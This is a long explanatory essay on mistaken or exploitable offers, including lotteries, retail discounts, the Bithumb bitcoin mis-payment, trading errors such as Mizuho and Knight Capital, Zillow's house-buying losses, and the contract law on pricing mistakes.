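The Massachusetts state lottery could have calculated the value of its offer, whereas Hoover had to guess how customers would behave. In 2004 the lottery introduced Cash WinFall, in which players paid $2 for a ticket and picked six numbers from 1 to 46. *And Now For Something Completely Different* (2012), a blog post, explains that the game capped its jackpot, unlike most lotteries. If the jackpot reached $2 million and nobody matched all six numbers, the money "rolled down" to the players who had matched five, four or three.

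There are 9,366,819 ways to choose six numbers from 46, so a ticket had one chance in 9.4 million of winning the jackpot. The odds of the smaller prizes come from the same kind of counting:

| Numbers matched | Chance | Ordinary prize | Average value per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 in 39,028 | $4,000 | $0.10 |
| Four | 1 in 801 | $150 | $0.19 |
| Three | 1 in 47 | $5 | $0.11 |
| Two | 1 in 6.8 | A free ticket | At most $0.29 |

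The cash prizes for three, four and five numbers were worth about 40 cents per ticket. A $1 million jackpot added 11 cents, and the free tickets added at most 29 cents. On an ordinary day, a player paid $2 for a ticket worth about 80 cents, a low return even for a lottery.

A roll-down changed this, because money that earlier players had lost went to the people who held tickets for one particular draw. Leaving out the free tickets,

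> value of a ticket ≈ $0.40 + money rolling down ÷ tickets sold

If $2 million rolled down and the lottery sold 1 million tickets, a $2 ticket was worth $2.40 on average. Tickets stayed profitable until sales reached 1.25 million. The average is the same if somebody wins the jackpot, because the $2 million still goes to ticket holders, but the other players then get none of it.

Buying in bulk turned the good average of $2.40 into a fairly dependable income. A person with ten tickets would win no cash about four times in five. Someone with 100,000 tickets could expect to match three numbers about 2,100 times, four numbers 125 times and five numbers two or three times.

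James Harvey was one of the first to see this. The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012) describes how Harvey was comparing lottery games for an independent study project in January 2005, just before his last semester at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He noticed the roll-down and worked out within a few days that he could profit from it. Two other syndicates formed around a Michigan retiree and a pair of biomedical researchers. According to UPI (2012), the state Inspector General found that the syndicates had spent $40 million on tickets over seven years and won an estimated $48 million. This 20% return matches the example above partly by luck, since ticket sales varied from draw to draw.

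The groups could also cause a roll-down that other players didn't expect. Part of the price of each ticket went into the jackpot, so a large enough purchase could push the jackpot over the cap. CBS News' *State Treasurer Wants Review Of Cash WinFall Lottery Game* reports that a group led by an MIT graduate had bought more than 80% of the tickets for one drawing and won nearly all the prize money.

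The state kept its share of every ticket, whoever bought it, so the syndicates increased its revenue. The syndicates' profit came from people who played on ordinary days, whose losing tickets had filled the jackpot. The extra revenue probably explains why lottery officials, who had known about the flaw for years, bent the rules to let the groups buy hundreds of thousands of tickets. One supervisor asked in an email, "How do I become part of the club when I retire?" The Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* acknowledges that the Treasurer asked for an investigation only after the Boston Globe had written about the game in 2011. The lottery closed the game early the next year.

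Cash WinFall could never give away more than players had put in, so a reviewer who checked only for losses to the sponsor would have approved it. The flaw shows up only when you calculate what a ticket was worth on the best day to play, because the game looked like any other lottery when averaged over all draws.

### Half-price Call of Duty

In October 2026 the British supermarket chain Asda offered new online customers £30 off a first order of £60 or more if they agreed to receive marketing emails. Shoppers noticed that the discount also applied to electronics. LADbible's *People are having orders cancelled after using £30 off 'hack'* (2026) describes a large number of orders for the new Call of Duty game, which people could buy for half price by adding a few small food items to the basket.

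A supermarket that gives away £30 presumably hopes to gain a household that will shop there every week. The offer is fairly safe while people spend it on groceries, because few of them want £60 of extra food, and food is hard to resell. A newly released game is riskier, because buyers can easily resell it, and those who keep it have no particular reason to come back for groceries. For any discount, it helps to find the item in the catalogue that would resell for nearly full price, and work out how much the discount is worth to someone who buys only that item.

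People could again profit most by claiming the offer repeatedly, and a TikTok post urged them to register with several email addresses. That was cheating, unlike buying one game through one genuine account. Asda paused the promotion after finding what its spokesperson called "a significant number of orders that do not qualify", but it is unclear from LADbible's report whether this meant repeat sign-ups, the games or both. Some shoppers had their orders cancelled, and one complained of being offered a £5 voucher because the game was out of stock.

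People who described themselves as Asda staff wrote on Reddit that nobody had warned them about the offer and that their shops had more than 1,000 orders or items to pick. Anonymous posts are weak evidence of the numbers, but they point to an easily forgotten labour cost, because staff have to collect each basket by hand, including the sweets that bring the total up to £60.

Asda had been more careful a year earlier. It limited a £10 discount to the first 60,000 customers, according to loveMONEY's *Asda shopping tips* (2025), so the discounts could not cost more than £600,000.

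### Pepsi's number 349

Pepsi could afford the terms of its 1992 "Number Fever" promotion in the Philippines. The company printed three-digit numbers inside bottle caps, and television news announced a winning number each evening. Most prizes were small, but a few caps were worth 1 million pesos, or about $40,000.

On 25 May the news announced 349 as the winning number for the top prize. Pepsi had already printed about 800,000 caps with 349 as a losing number. The mix-up seems to have arisen when Pepsi extended the promotion and needed more winning numbers. Paying every holder in full would have cost 800 billion pesos, about $32 billion.

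Pepsi refused, saying the caps lacked the security code of a genuine winner. It offered 500 pesos a cap as a goodwill gesture, and nearly half a million people accepted, costing Pepsi about 240 million pesos. Others rioted and attacked Pepsi's lorries and bottling plants, and at least five people died. The American lawsuit Leonard v. Pepsico, over a fighter jet in a Pepsi advertisement, depended on whether the offer was a joke, but people in Manila had no reason to think the announcement on the evening news was one.

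The Philippine Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that Pepsi did not owe the prizes. The security code thus helped limit what the company had to pay, but it did not prevent the anger, because people at home compared their caps with the three digits on the screen. Before the broadcast, Pepsi could have avoided the affair by counting how many caps carried the number and multiplying that count by the prize amount.

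### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoin

On 6 February 2026 Bithumb, one of South Korea's two largest cryptocurrency exchanges, made a similar error, and its software carried it out immediately. Bithumb meant to pay the winners of a "random box" promotion 620,000 won in total, about $400, in prizes of 2,000 to 50,000 won. Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin, considers legal action* (2026) reports that Bithumb entered the payment in bitcoin instead of won. It credited its customers with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 60 trillion won, or nearly $40 billion.

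Reports differ on how many people received them. Traders Union's *Bithumb announces compensation after erroneous 620,000 BTC payout* (2026) gives 695, citing the company's announcement. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) gives 249, citing data that the financial supervisor and the exchanges later submitted to a member of parliament. The larger figure probably counts everyone who bought a box, since the Asia Business Daily's *They Promised 2,000 Won, but Hundreds of Billions Landed* says that about 700 users had bought one and roughly 240 had opened theirs. The lower figure also fits the total better, because most recipients got 2,000 bitcoin, and 695 payments of that size would have come to 1.39 million, far more than the 620,000 paid out.

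The 620,000 bitcoin that Bithumb credited by mistake far exceeded its holdings. It held 175 bitcoin of its own and 42,619 that belonged to customers, according to its figures for the third quarter of 2025, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. When customers trade on such an exchange, it changes the balances in its own database and moves real coins only when someone withdraws them. Staff could create balances in the database with no coins behind them, and the recipients could sell these to other customers as if they were real.

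The payout went through at about 7 p.m. An employee discovered the error some 20 minutes later while checking a test account for the promotion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Concludes Inspection of 'Bithumb Erroneous Payment Incident'*. By about 7:30, recipients' sales had pushed the price of bitcoin on Bithumb down from more than 98 million won to 81.11 million, while prices elsewhere were unaffected. According to Bithumb's timeline, it froze the affected accounts 35 minutes after the payout. The Asia Business Daily reports that the exchange blocked deposits and withdrawals at around 7:40. The price reached its lowest point about ten minutes after Bithumb learned of the error, so a way to halt trading immediately would have prevented at least some of the damage.

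In that time, 86 of the 249 recipients sold 1,788 bitcoin between them. Nearly two thirds sold nothing, even though the average recipient had more than $150 million in their account. Some may have realised they could not keep the money, and others may not have looked at their phones.

Bithumb recovered the other 618,212 bitcoin the same day by correcting its database. It used company assets to cover the coins customers had sold, and got most of the proceeds back. Early the next morning it was still missing the equivalent of 125 bitcoin, worth 13 billion won. Customers had withdrawn about 3 billion won of this to their bank accounts and apparently spent the rest on other cryptocurrencies. Staff then contacted the sellers one by one to persuade them to return the money.

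Financial News expected Bithumb to win any civil claim, because it had advertised a top prize of 50,000 won and nobody could have believed they had won 2,000 bitcoin. Criminal charges looked less certain, because in 2021 South Korea's Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of a man who moved bitcoin that someone had sent him by mistake. Bithumb went to court, and by late November 2026 there were four lawsuits over the return of the payouts, according to *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026).

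Other customers also lost money when they panicked and sold their own bitcoin as the price fell. Bithumb promised to repay their losses in full plus 10%. It also promised 20,000 won to everyone who had been logged in at the time, and waived trading fees for a week. Lee puts the compensation at about 2.5 billion won, or $1.6 million. These customers had not accepted a mistaken offer, so an estimate that counts only people who did would leave them out.

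### Which checks would have stopped the payout

Bithumb used to require several approvals for a payment. Its chief executive told parliament that the company had left this step out while upgrading its system, as Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026) reports. The company also had not set up a separate account for promotions, which would have limited the payout to that account's balance. The chief executive confirmed to a lawmaker that the exchange could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoin, nearly half of all that can ever exist.

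Regulators then inspected all five of the country's major exchanges and found that Bithumb's weaknesses were common. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), three of the five compared customers' balances with the coins in their wallets only once a day, and the exchanges were poorly prepared to halt trading automatically. 채 (2026), in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*, adds that four made payouts on one person's approval and four did not automatically compare planned payouts with actual ones. The commission said it would require exchanges to compare balances every five minutes, halt automatically after a large mismatch, and get extra approvals for large payments. Software would also have to block any payout whose unit or quantity differed from the plan.

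The five-minute comparison would have left people less time to sell, but it would not have prevented the payout, and 249 people could still have sold a lot of bitcoin in five minutes. A second approver might have prevented it, though less reliably than it seems, because the number the employee entered, 620,000, matched the plan. A tired colleague could have checked the number and missed that the currency was BTC instead of KRW.

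Fatigue doesn't affect software that compares a payout's unit and quantity with the plan, but someone has to enter the plan correctly. The exchange can also compare the payout with its reserves, which doesn't require the plan. Bithumb's system could have refused to credit more than the 175 bitcoin that the company itself owned, whether the excess came from a wrong unit, an extra zero or a dishonest employee.

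The industry had also had a warning in 2018. Samsung Securities, a South Korean broker, meant to pay employees a dividend of 1,000 won per share but instead credited them with 1,000 shares for each one they held. The error put 2.8 billion nonexistent shares in employees' accounts, and some employees sold theirs before the firm could stop them.

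## Quotes left open in trading and home buying

Bithumb's customers had about half an hour to sell bitcoin that did not exist. On a stock exchange, professional traders can take an out-of-date price within millionths of a second. Share dealers have therefore had to think more carefully than shops or airlines about how long an offer stays open, and exchanges have written rules for undoing trades made by mistake. Home buying is much slower, but Zillow, an American property website, still lost hundreds of millions of dollars because too many owners accepted its offers.

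### The race to take an out-of-date quote

A dealer's quote is an offer that can go out of date while it is still open. Suppose a dealer is offering shares at £10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth £10.05. Until the dealer's cancellation reaches the exchange's computer, anyone can buy at £10.00 and make five pence a share. Traders call the old quote "stale" and call taking it "sniping".

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, dealers lose to customers who have information the dealers lack. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed that dealers also lose when everyone learns the news at the same moment, because exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the news, and one is the dealer trying to cancel its quote while the other nine are trying to buy. The dealer's message will arrive first only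 about one time in ten. A faster computer improves the dealer's odds only until the other firms match its speed.

The news is often a price change in another market. When futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jump in Chicago, every fund that tracks the index is briefly mispriced. Budish and his co-authors estimated that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year. Firms have built microwave links between cities and rented rooftops next to exchanges to reach the mispriced quotes first.

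For a long time nobody could measure the total cost, because ordinary market data leave out failed messages and so show only the winner of each race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for nine weeks in autumn 2015, which included failed attempts to trade or cancel. A typical large British stock had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner usually beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races the loser's message arrived slightly earlier, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put the winner's message ahead.

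NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* counts about 71,000 races a day across the 350 stocks in its sample. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races lost the winner money within a second, but races made up 22% of trading volume in the largest 100 stocks. Six firms won 82% of races. They took about 80% of the shares traded in races and supplied 42%, so on balance they profited from slower firms' quotes.

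Aquilina and colleagues estimated that dealers pass on to their customers a cost of roughly half a basis point of trading volume, or £5 on a £100,000 trade, and that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. They put the worldwide total for shares at about $5 billion a year, extrapolating from nine weeks of data from one exchange. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) cites a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion from the same research. The true figure may have risen or fallen since 2015.

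Similar races probably happen in other markets. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats races as the leading explanation for Chicago futures orders that arrive within microseconds of each other, but can't confirm this because the exchange's public data don't include the losers' messages. In the automated cryptocurrency pools that Adadurov and colleagues studied, traders take a stale quote once it differs from prices elsewhere by more than the pool's fee, and the pool's depositors bear the loss, as *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) explains. A depositor who sees this coming can withdraw first, which leaves more of the loss to those who stay.

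Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that being a microsecond faster would hardly matter. In the £10.00 example, the dealer would usually have time to cancel before the next batch. Otherwise, nine snipers would bid against each other in the same auction and push the price up to about £10.05, so most of the profit from the stale quote would go to the dealer.

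### Mizuho's one-yen shares

Traders can gain far more from typing errors than from sniping, which takes small sums from quotes that were right a moment earlier. On 8 December 2005, J-Com, a Japanese recruitment company, joined the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A customer of Mizuho Securities, a large broker, wanted to sell one share for 610,000 yen, about $5,000. A Mizuho employee swapped the two numbers and offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. According to CBS News, this was 41 times as many shares as J-Com had. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005) reports that staff ignored warnings on Mizuho's computer.

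The order reached the exchange at 9:27 a.m. J-Com shares had not yet traded, because buyers were bidding 672,000 yen and too few people were selling. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To all investors and concerned parties concerning the stock* reports that Mizuho's huge sell order met this demand, so the shares opened at 672,000 yen. The system then automatically limited the day's prices to within 100,000 yen of the opening price. Mizuho's one-yen offer was far below that range, so the system treated the unsold part as an offer at 572,000 yen. It then sold shares to one bidder after another as the price fell towards that level.

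Mizuho noticed within minutes and tried several times to cancel the order, but a fault in the exchange's software blocked cancellations when the system had moved an order to the limit price and buyers were still trading against it. The exchange at first said Mizuho had filled in the cancellation wrongly, and later apologised for that.

Without the price limit, buyers could have bought shares worth hundreds of thousands of yen for one yen each. But the limit did not restrict how many shares could be sold. Mizuho had sold far more shares than existed, so it could not deliver them and had to settle with the buyers in cash. Wright, in *Japan: TSE sued over Mizuho keystroke blunder*, puts the settlement at 912,000 yen a share and Mizuho's loss at more than 40 billion yen. Mizuho lost 340,000 yen on each share it sold at 572,000 yen. A rule against selling more shares than a company has issued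 would have blocked the order at any price.

Many of the buyers were professionals. UBS and several other securities firms agreed to give up their profits after government ministers and the press criticised them. Takashi Kotegawa, a private trader, made about 2 billion yen and became famous for it.

Mizuho sued the exchange for about 41.5 billion yen, and in 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded it about 10.7 billion, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice regarding judgment in litigation against Tokyo Stock Exchange Inc* (2013). The court held the exchange liable only for losses after the point at which it should have halted trading, and reduced the damages by 30% for Mizuho's own carelessness. Both sides appealed. Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. ("TSE")* (2015) reports that the Supreme Court rejected both appeals, almost ten years after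 the mistaken order. The broker bore most of the loss from its mistake, even though it had tried to withdraw the offer and the exchange's software had blocked the withdrawal.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because its software kept sending orders that customers had not asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

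The faulty program was an order router, which takes a customer's order and sends it to exchanges in smaller pieces. It contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold so it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

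In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed it on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

From about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the reused setting still had its old meaning on the eighth server, so it started Power Peg. With no counter to stop it, the server kept trading after each customer's order was complete. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small orders.

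Staff tried to fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

Few of the trades were at absurd prices. Knight lost about 7% on an unwanted position of $6.65 billion, and a share can move that much on an ordinary bad day. Knight had a price check that stopped the router from bidding more than 9.5% above the market or selling more than 9.5% below it. The SEC points out that the check didn't limit the number of orders within that range. It also didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, which included the 212 orders.

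A limit on quantity would have worked better. Knight had a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. A monitoring screen showed the growing position to senior staff. It did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk quoted prices from test data left in the system. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. According to SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, much less than its trading losses.

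### Bands, halts and checks

Much of the American system for stopping such trades dates from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some dealers had withdrawn their quotes, so automatic orders to sell at any price were matched with token bids that nobody had expected to use. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded for one cent.

Regulators responded with price bands, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down. For most large American stocks, trades during most of the day must be within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. The band is wider for smaller and cheaper stocks. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, which gives people time to find out whether the cause is news or a mistake. Trading across the whole market also halts if the S&P 500 falls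 far enough in a day, with the first halt at 7%.

Bands follow the market, so they limit how fast a price can move more than how far it can go. They would have stopped the one-cent trades in Accenture, but probably only part of Knight's trading, since most of the stocks it traded moved by much less than 10%.

In November 2010, the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders before sending them. Their systems must refuse orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking it. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its checks and judged them sufficient without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A check before sending prevents a commitment from being made, whereas a halt only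 prevents further commitments after some have been made.

A fault in a safeguard can also cause an incident. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes price bands led to trading halts in about 40 stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares appeared to have fallen by more than 99%, from over $620,000 to $185.10. The exchange later cancelled all trades in those shares at or below $603,718.30 from around the time of the error.

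Some people who tried to take this mistaken offer ended up buying at a far higher price. Interactive Brokers, an online broker, told its investors that customers had placed orders during the halt to buy Berkshire shares at whatever price was available, apparently expecting to pay about $185. When trading resumed, the price was $648,000, and their orders pushed it as high as $741,971. The exchange did not cancel those purchases. Interactive Brokers took over many of the customers' positions and lost about $48 million. Unlike a shopper who sees the final price of a £10 coffee machine before paying, these customers had agreed to pay any price.

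### Who loses when an exchange cancels trades

American exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was too far from the market. For many years the usual threshold for shares above $50 was 3% in normal trading hours, with wider thresholds when many stocks were affected. A party to the trade generally had 30 minutes to ask for a review. Since 2022, exchanges have mostly left trades alone if they took place inside a working price band, so traders know in advance which trades will stand.

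Exchanges can instead choose the threshold for cancelling trades afterwards. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the level just before it, so someone who had bought at a 55% discount kept the bargain. In Knight's case, the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had made most of its bad trades at fairly normal prices, so it had to keep nearly all of them.

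When mistaken trades stand, whoever made the mistake takes the loss, which gives firms a good reason to check their orders. But people who made no mistake can also lose money. Many investors leave a "stop-loss" order, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Someone else's error can push the price low enough to trigger the order, and the investor then sells at the bottom.

Cancelling the trades moves the loss to the people who accepted the mistaken prices, and they may no longer have the profit. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at a mistaken price of $20 and sells them a minute later for $48. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold 1,000 shares that she doesn't own. Buying them at the proper price of $50 costs her $2,000 more than she received. People who buy during a crash help to end it, and they will be less willing to buy if they expect an exchange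 to take away their gains but not their losses.

American rules for shares do not apply to cryptocurrency exchanges, which mostly make their own. In November 2026 the price of bitcoin fell to about C$24,250 on the Canadian-dollar market of Kraken, one of the larger exchanges, and Kraken let the trades stand. The people who gained had left standing offers to buy at low prices. A standing offer usually exposes its maker to loss, but an absurdly low bid is fairly safe, and it makes money when somebody else makes a mistake or has to sell in a hurry. The sellers may feel that Kraken should have protected them, but reversing trades is also risky for an exchange. In Singapore, the trading firm B2C2 sued the exchange Quoine for doing so.

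### How accurate offers can lose money

Zillow lost money on houses without making a typing error. In 2018 it began buying homes directly from owners through a service called Zillow Offers. It estimated a house's value, made a cash offer, did some repairs and tried to resell within a few months. In February 2021 it began using the "Zestimate", its public estimate of a home's value, as an initial cash offer for eligible houses in more than 20 cities. This put Zillow in a position much like that of a share dealer with thousands of open quotes.

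An owner knows about things like a neighbour's drum kit or damp in the back bedroom, which don't show up in the floor area and recent sales that an algorithm uses to price the house. Suppose a company wants to buy from 1,000 owners, each with a house worth exactly $400,000. Its estimates are right on average, but half are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. It offers each owner its estimate, so 500 owners get an offer of $420,000 and 500 get $380,000.

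If the owners know what their houses are worth, only the first 500 accept. The company pays $420,000 for each house, resells it for $400,000 and loses $10 million in all. Its estimates are 5% too high on the houses it buys, even though they are correct on average across all 1,000.

Real sellers will accept a bit less to avoid viewings and months of uncertainty. Suppose that every owner would take $388,000, which is 3% below the full value. The company can then choose how far to bid above or below its estimates:

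| Company's offer | Offers made | Houses bought | Profit or loss before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimate | $420,000 or $380,000 | 500 | −$10 million |
| $32,000 below its estimate | $388,000 or $348,000 | 500 | +$6 million |
| $8,000 above its estimate | $428,000 or $388,000 | 1,000 | −$8 million |

The company makes money only by bidding well below its own estimates and accepting that half the owners will refuse. It still has to pay for repairs, agents and interest out of the $12,000 it earns on each house. To buy more houses, it would have to raise its offers, and the profit on the extra houses wouldn't cover the higher price it paid for all the others. If its errors shrank to 1%, the offers would be $404,000 and $396,000, and the company could cut both by $8,000 and still buy every house at a profit.

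Competition makes the problem worse. An owner who asks three companies for offers will probably accept the highest, which is likely to come from the company that most overestimated the house's value. Economists call this the winner's curse.

### Why Zillow stopped buying houses

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. In its third-quarter report, it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its business of buying and selling homes reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million for 2021. The chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated."

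Almost a year before Zillow gave up, research had suggested that the business would be hard to expand. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2020) studied companies that buy homes by algorithm and found that they resold houses quickly, for about 5% more than they paid. A simple statistical model explained most of the companies' prices, which suggests that they ignored whatever the model couldn't measure. They also concentrated on places where houses were easy to sell and value.

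The paper then models the market to explain this caution. Sellers value speed, but a careful valuation takes time, and a hasty one attracts owners whose houses are worse than they look. Mistakes are costlier on houses that are hard to resell, because the company has to hold them for longer. In the model, the companies can make money only on houses that are easy to sell and price, and the owners of those houses least need a quick buyer. Better pricing technology helps only a little, because slow resale remains a problem. These results depend on how well the model fits the real market, but the companies' choice of cities and houses is consistent with them.

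Adverse selection only partly explains what happened to Zillow. It should have cost the company money steadily, but in the second quarter of 2021 Zillow made more on each house than it had planned, because prices rose faster than it expected between purchase and sale. Then the rise slowed, and houses that it had priced for a hotter market were worth less than it had paid. Barton's explanation is this forecasting error, which differs from adverse selection because a bad forecast for a whole city makes every offer there too high, however honest the owners are. Zillow also inspected houses before it completed a purchase, so it could have caught some of what the owners knew.

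Zillow may also have chosen to overpay, which is the third row of the table. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company deliberately raised its offers in 2021, after offers that were too low for the rising market had left it behind its targets for buying houses. Zillow also blamed a shortage of builders, and in October it stopped signing new purchase contracts while it worked through a backlog of repairs. Each extra month that a house sat empty cost interest and left more time for prices to fall.

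Comparing Zillow with Opendoor, its largest rival, gives some support to the last two explanations. Opendoor faced the same owners in many of the same cities and did not need a comparable write-down that autumn, so Zillow's own pricing or operations must have been worse in some way. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates hit the housing market. It had apparently set prices better than Zillow, or been luckier, but a bad forecast could still hurt it.

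Homeowners' response to Zillow's offers made its loss larger, whatever had made the offers too high. Zillow bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, just as the market was turning. Some of that growth was deliberate, but owners could also see local prices flattening, which made an offer based on the spring's optimism look better every week. A jump in acceptances looks like success to a company trying to grow, and Zillow had bought thousands more houses before it recorded the loss.

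## When the law holds a seller to a mistaken offer

Zillow could not return the houses it had overpaid for, because misjudging what something is worth is not grounds for undoing a contract. A seller who types the wrong price has a better chance of getting out of the sale. The outcome depends mostly on whether a contract had formed before anyone noticed the error, and on what the buyer knew.

### From order to contract

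A displayed price is usually an invitation for customers to make an offer, so a shop with ten kettles doesn't break a contract when it turns away the eleventh customer. The same rule protects sellers from misprints. In O'Keefe v. Lee Calan Imports (1970), a newspaper advertised a used Volvo for $1,095 instead of the $1,795 the dealer wanted. An Illinois appeals court ruled that the advertisement wasn't an offer, so the dealer could refuse to sell at the lower price.

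That dealer could spot the misprint when a customer came in and asked for the car. A seller whose software confirms orders automatically loses this chance. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), a dispute over cheap printers, both sides accepted that a contract had formed each time the shop's system recorded a "successful transaction", though no employee had looked at the orders. The same court's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes a 2007 English case that treated insurance in much the same way. Insurers had agreed their criteria with a software company, whose program issued policies to anyone who met them. An insurer had to honour such a policy even while it didn't know the policy existed.

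Online shops responded by delaying the point at which they accept an order. Legally India's *E-retailing and pricing mistakes* describes how Amazon's Indian site takes payment but confirms only that it has received the order. Under its terms, Amazon accepts the order when it ships the goods. Until then it can reject the order and refund the money, which gives it hours or days to notice a wrong price.

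Airlines and hotels can't wait that long, because travellers need to know they have a seat or room. They can instead reserve the right to cancel sales made at a mistaken price. The cruise line Holland America relied on its contract in 2006 after selling $1,399 cabins for $849, and told passengers to pay the difference or give up the cruise. Such clauses are common, but courts in many countries can refuse to enforce them if they are unfair to consumers.

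### Hare skins and a fighter jet

A seller that has accepted an order can still argue that the price was a mistake. Normally a person who makes a contract by mistake has to keep it, since people couldn't rely on contracts if either side could cancel by claiming to have meant something else. But under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which covers contracts where only one side was mistaken about the terms, a buyer who knows that the seller didn't mean the stated price can't hold the seller to it.

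The standard example is Hartog v Colin & Shields, an English case from 1939. The sellers offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per skin. About three skins weighed a pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The two sides had negotiated in prices per skin, as was usual in the trade. The judge concluded that the buyer "could not reasonably have supposed" that the sellers meant what they had written.

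The mistake has to be about the terms of the contract. In Smith v Hughes (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The appeal judges said he couldn't get out of the contract merely because the farmer had noticed his misunderstanding. He could do so only if he thought the farmer was promising him old oats and the farmer knew he thought so. Similarly, a bookshop that mistakes a valuable first edition for an ordinary copy and sells it for £3 generally can't undo the sale, even if the buyer was a dealer who recognised it. But a bookshop that typed £3 instead of £300 probably can, if the buyer noticed the error.

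In Leonard v. Pepsico (1999), an American judge had to decide whether Pepsi had made an offer. A television commercial showed prizes that customers could claim with points from drinks packaging. At the end, a teenager landed a Harrier fighter jet at his school, and a caption listed the jet at 7 million points. The promotion's rules let people buy points for ten cents each. John Leonard raised money from investors and sent in 15 points and a cheque for $700,008.50 to claim the jet, which was worth about $23 million.

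The judge ruled against Leonard for three reasons. Advertisements are generally not offers, there was no signed written contract, which New York required for a sale of this size, and no reasonable person would have thought that Pepsi was serious. Leonard insisted that he had believed it was, but that didn't help his case. Few pricing errors are so absurd that a seller could argue no reasonable person would believe them. A $9 airline ticket, for example, could be genuine, because airlines occasionally sell tickets at that price.

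### The S$66 printers

On 8 January 2003, an employee working on a training template accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett-Packard laser printer on several Singapore websites. On the two that Digilandmall ran, the price fell from S$3,854 to S$66 and the product description changed to "55". Nobody at the company noticed for five days. By 9:15 a.m. on 13 January, when a prospective customer asked whether the price was right, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. They stood to save about S$15.5 million off the list price.

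Six of the buyers sued when Digilandmall refused to deliver. They had heard about the price from one another in the middle of the night, and together they had ordered 1,606 printers, about two-fifths of the total. Several were accountants, and one was a lawyer who had told another buyer that the contracts were binding.

The buyers' own words damaged their case. A friend told the first buyer that he thought the posted price was wrong, and the buyer replied that he wanted "as many as I can!" He ordered 100, then emailed 54 friends and business contacts, saying he didn't know whether the price was an error. Another buyer claimed he was too busy thinking about his profit to consider whether the price was wrong, but he couldn't have estimated his profit without finding out what the printers were worth. The lawyer said he had thought the model might be obsolete, and the trial judge asked what he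 would have done with 100 obsolete printers.

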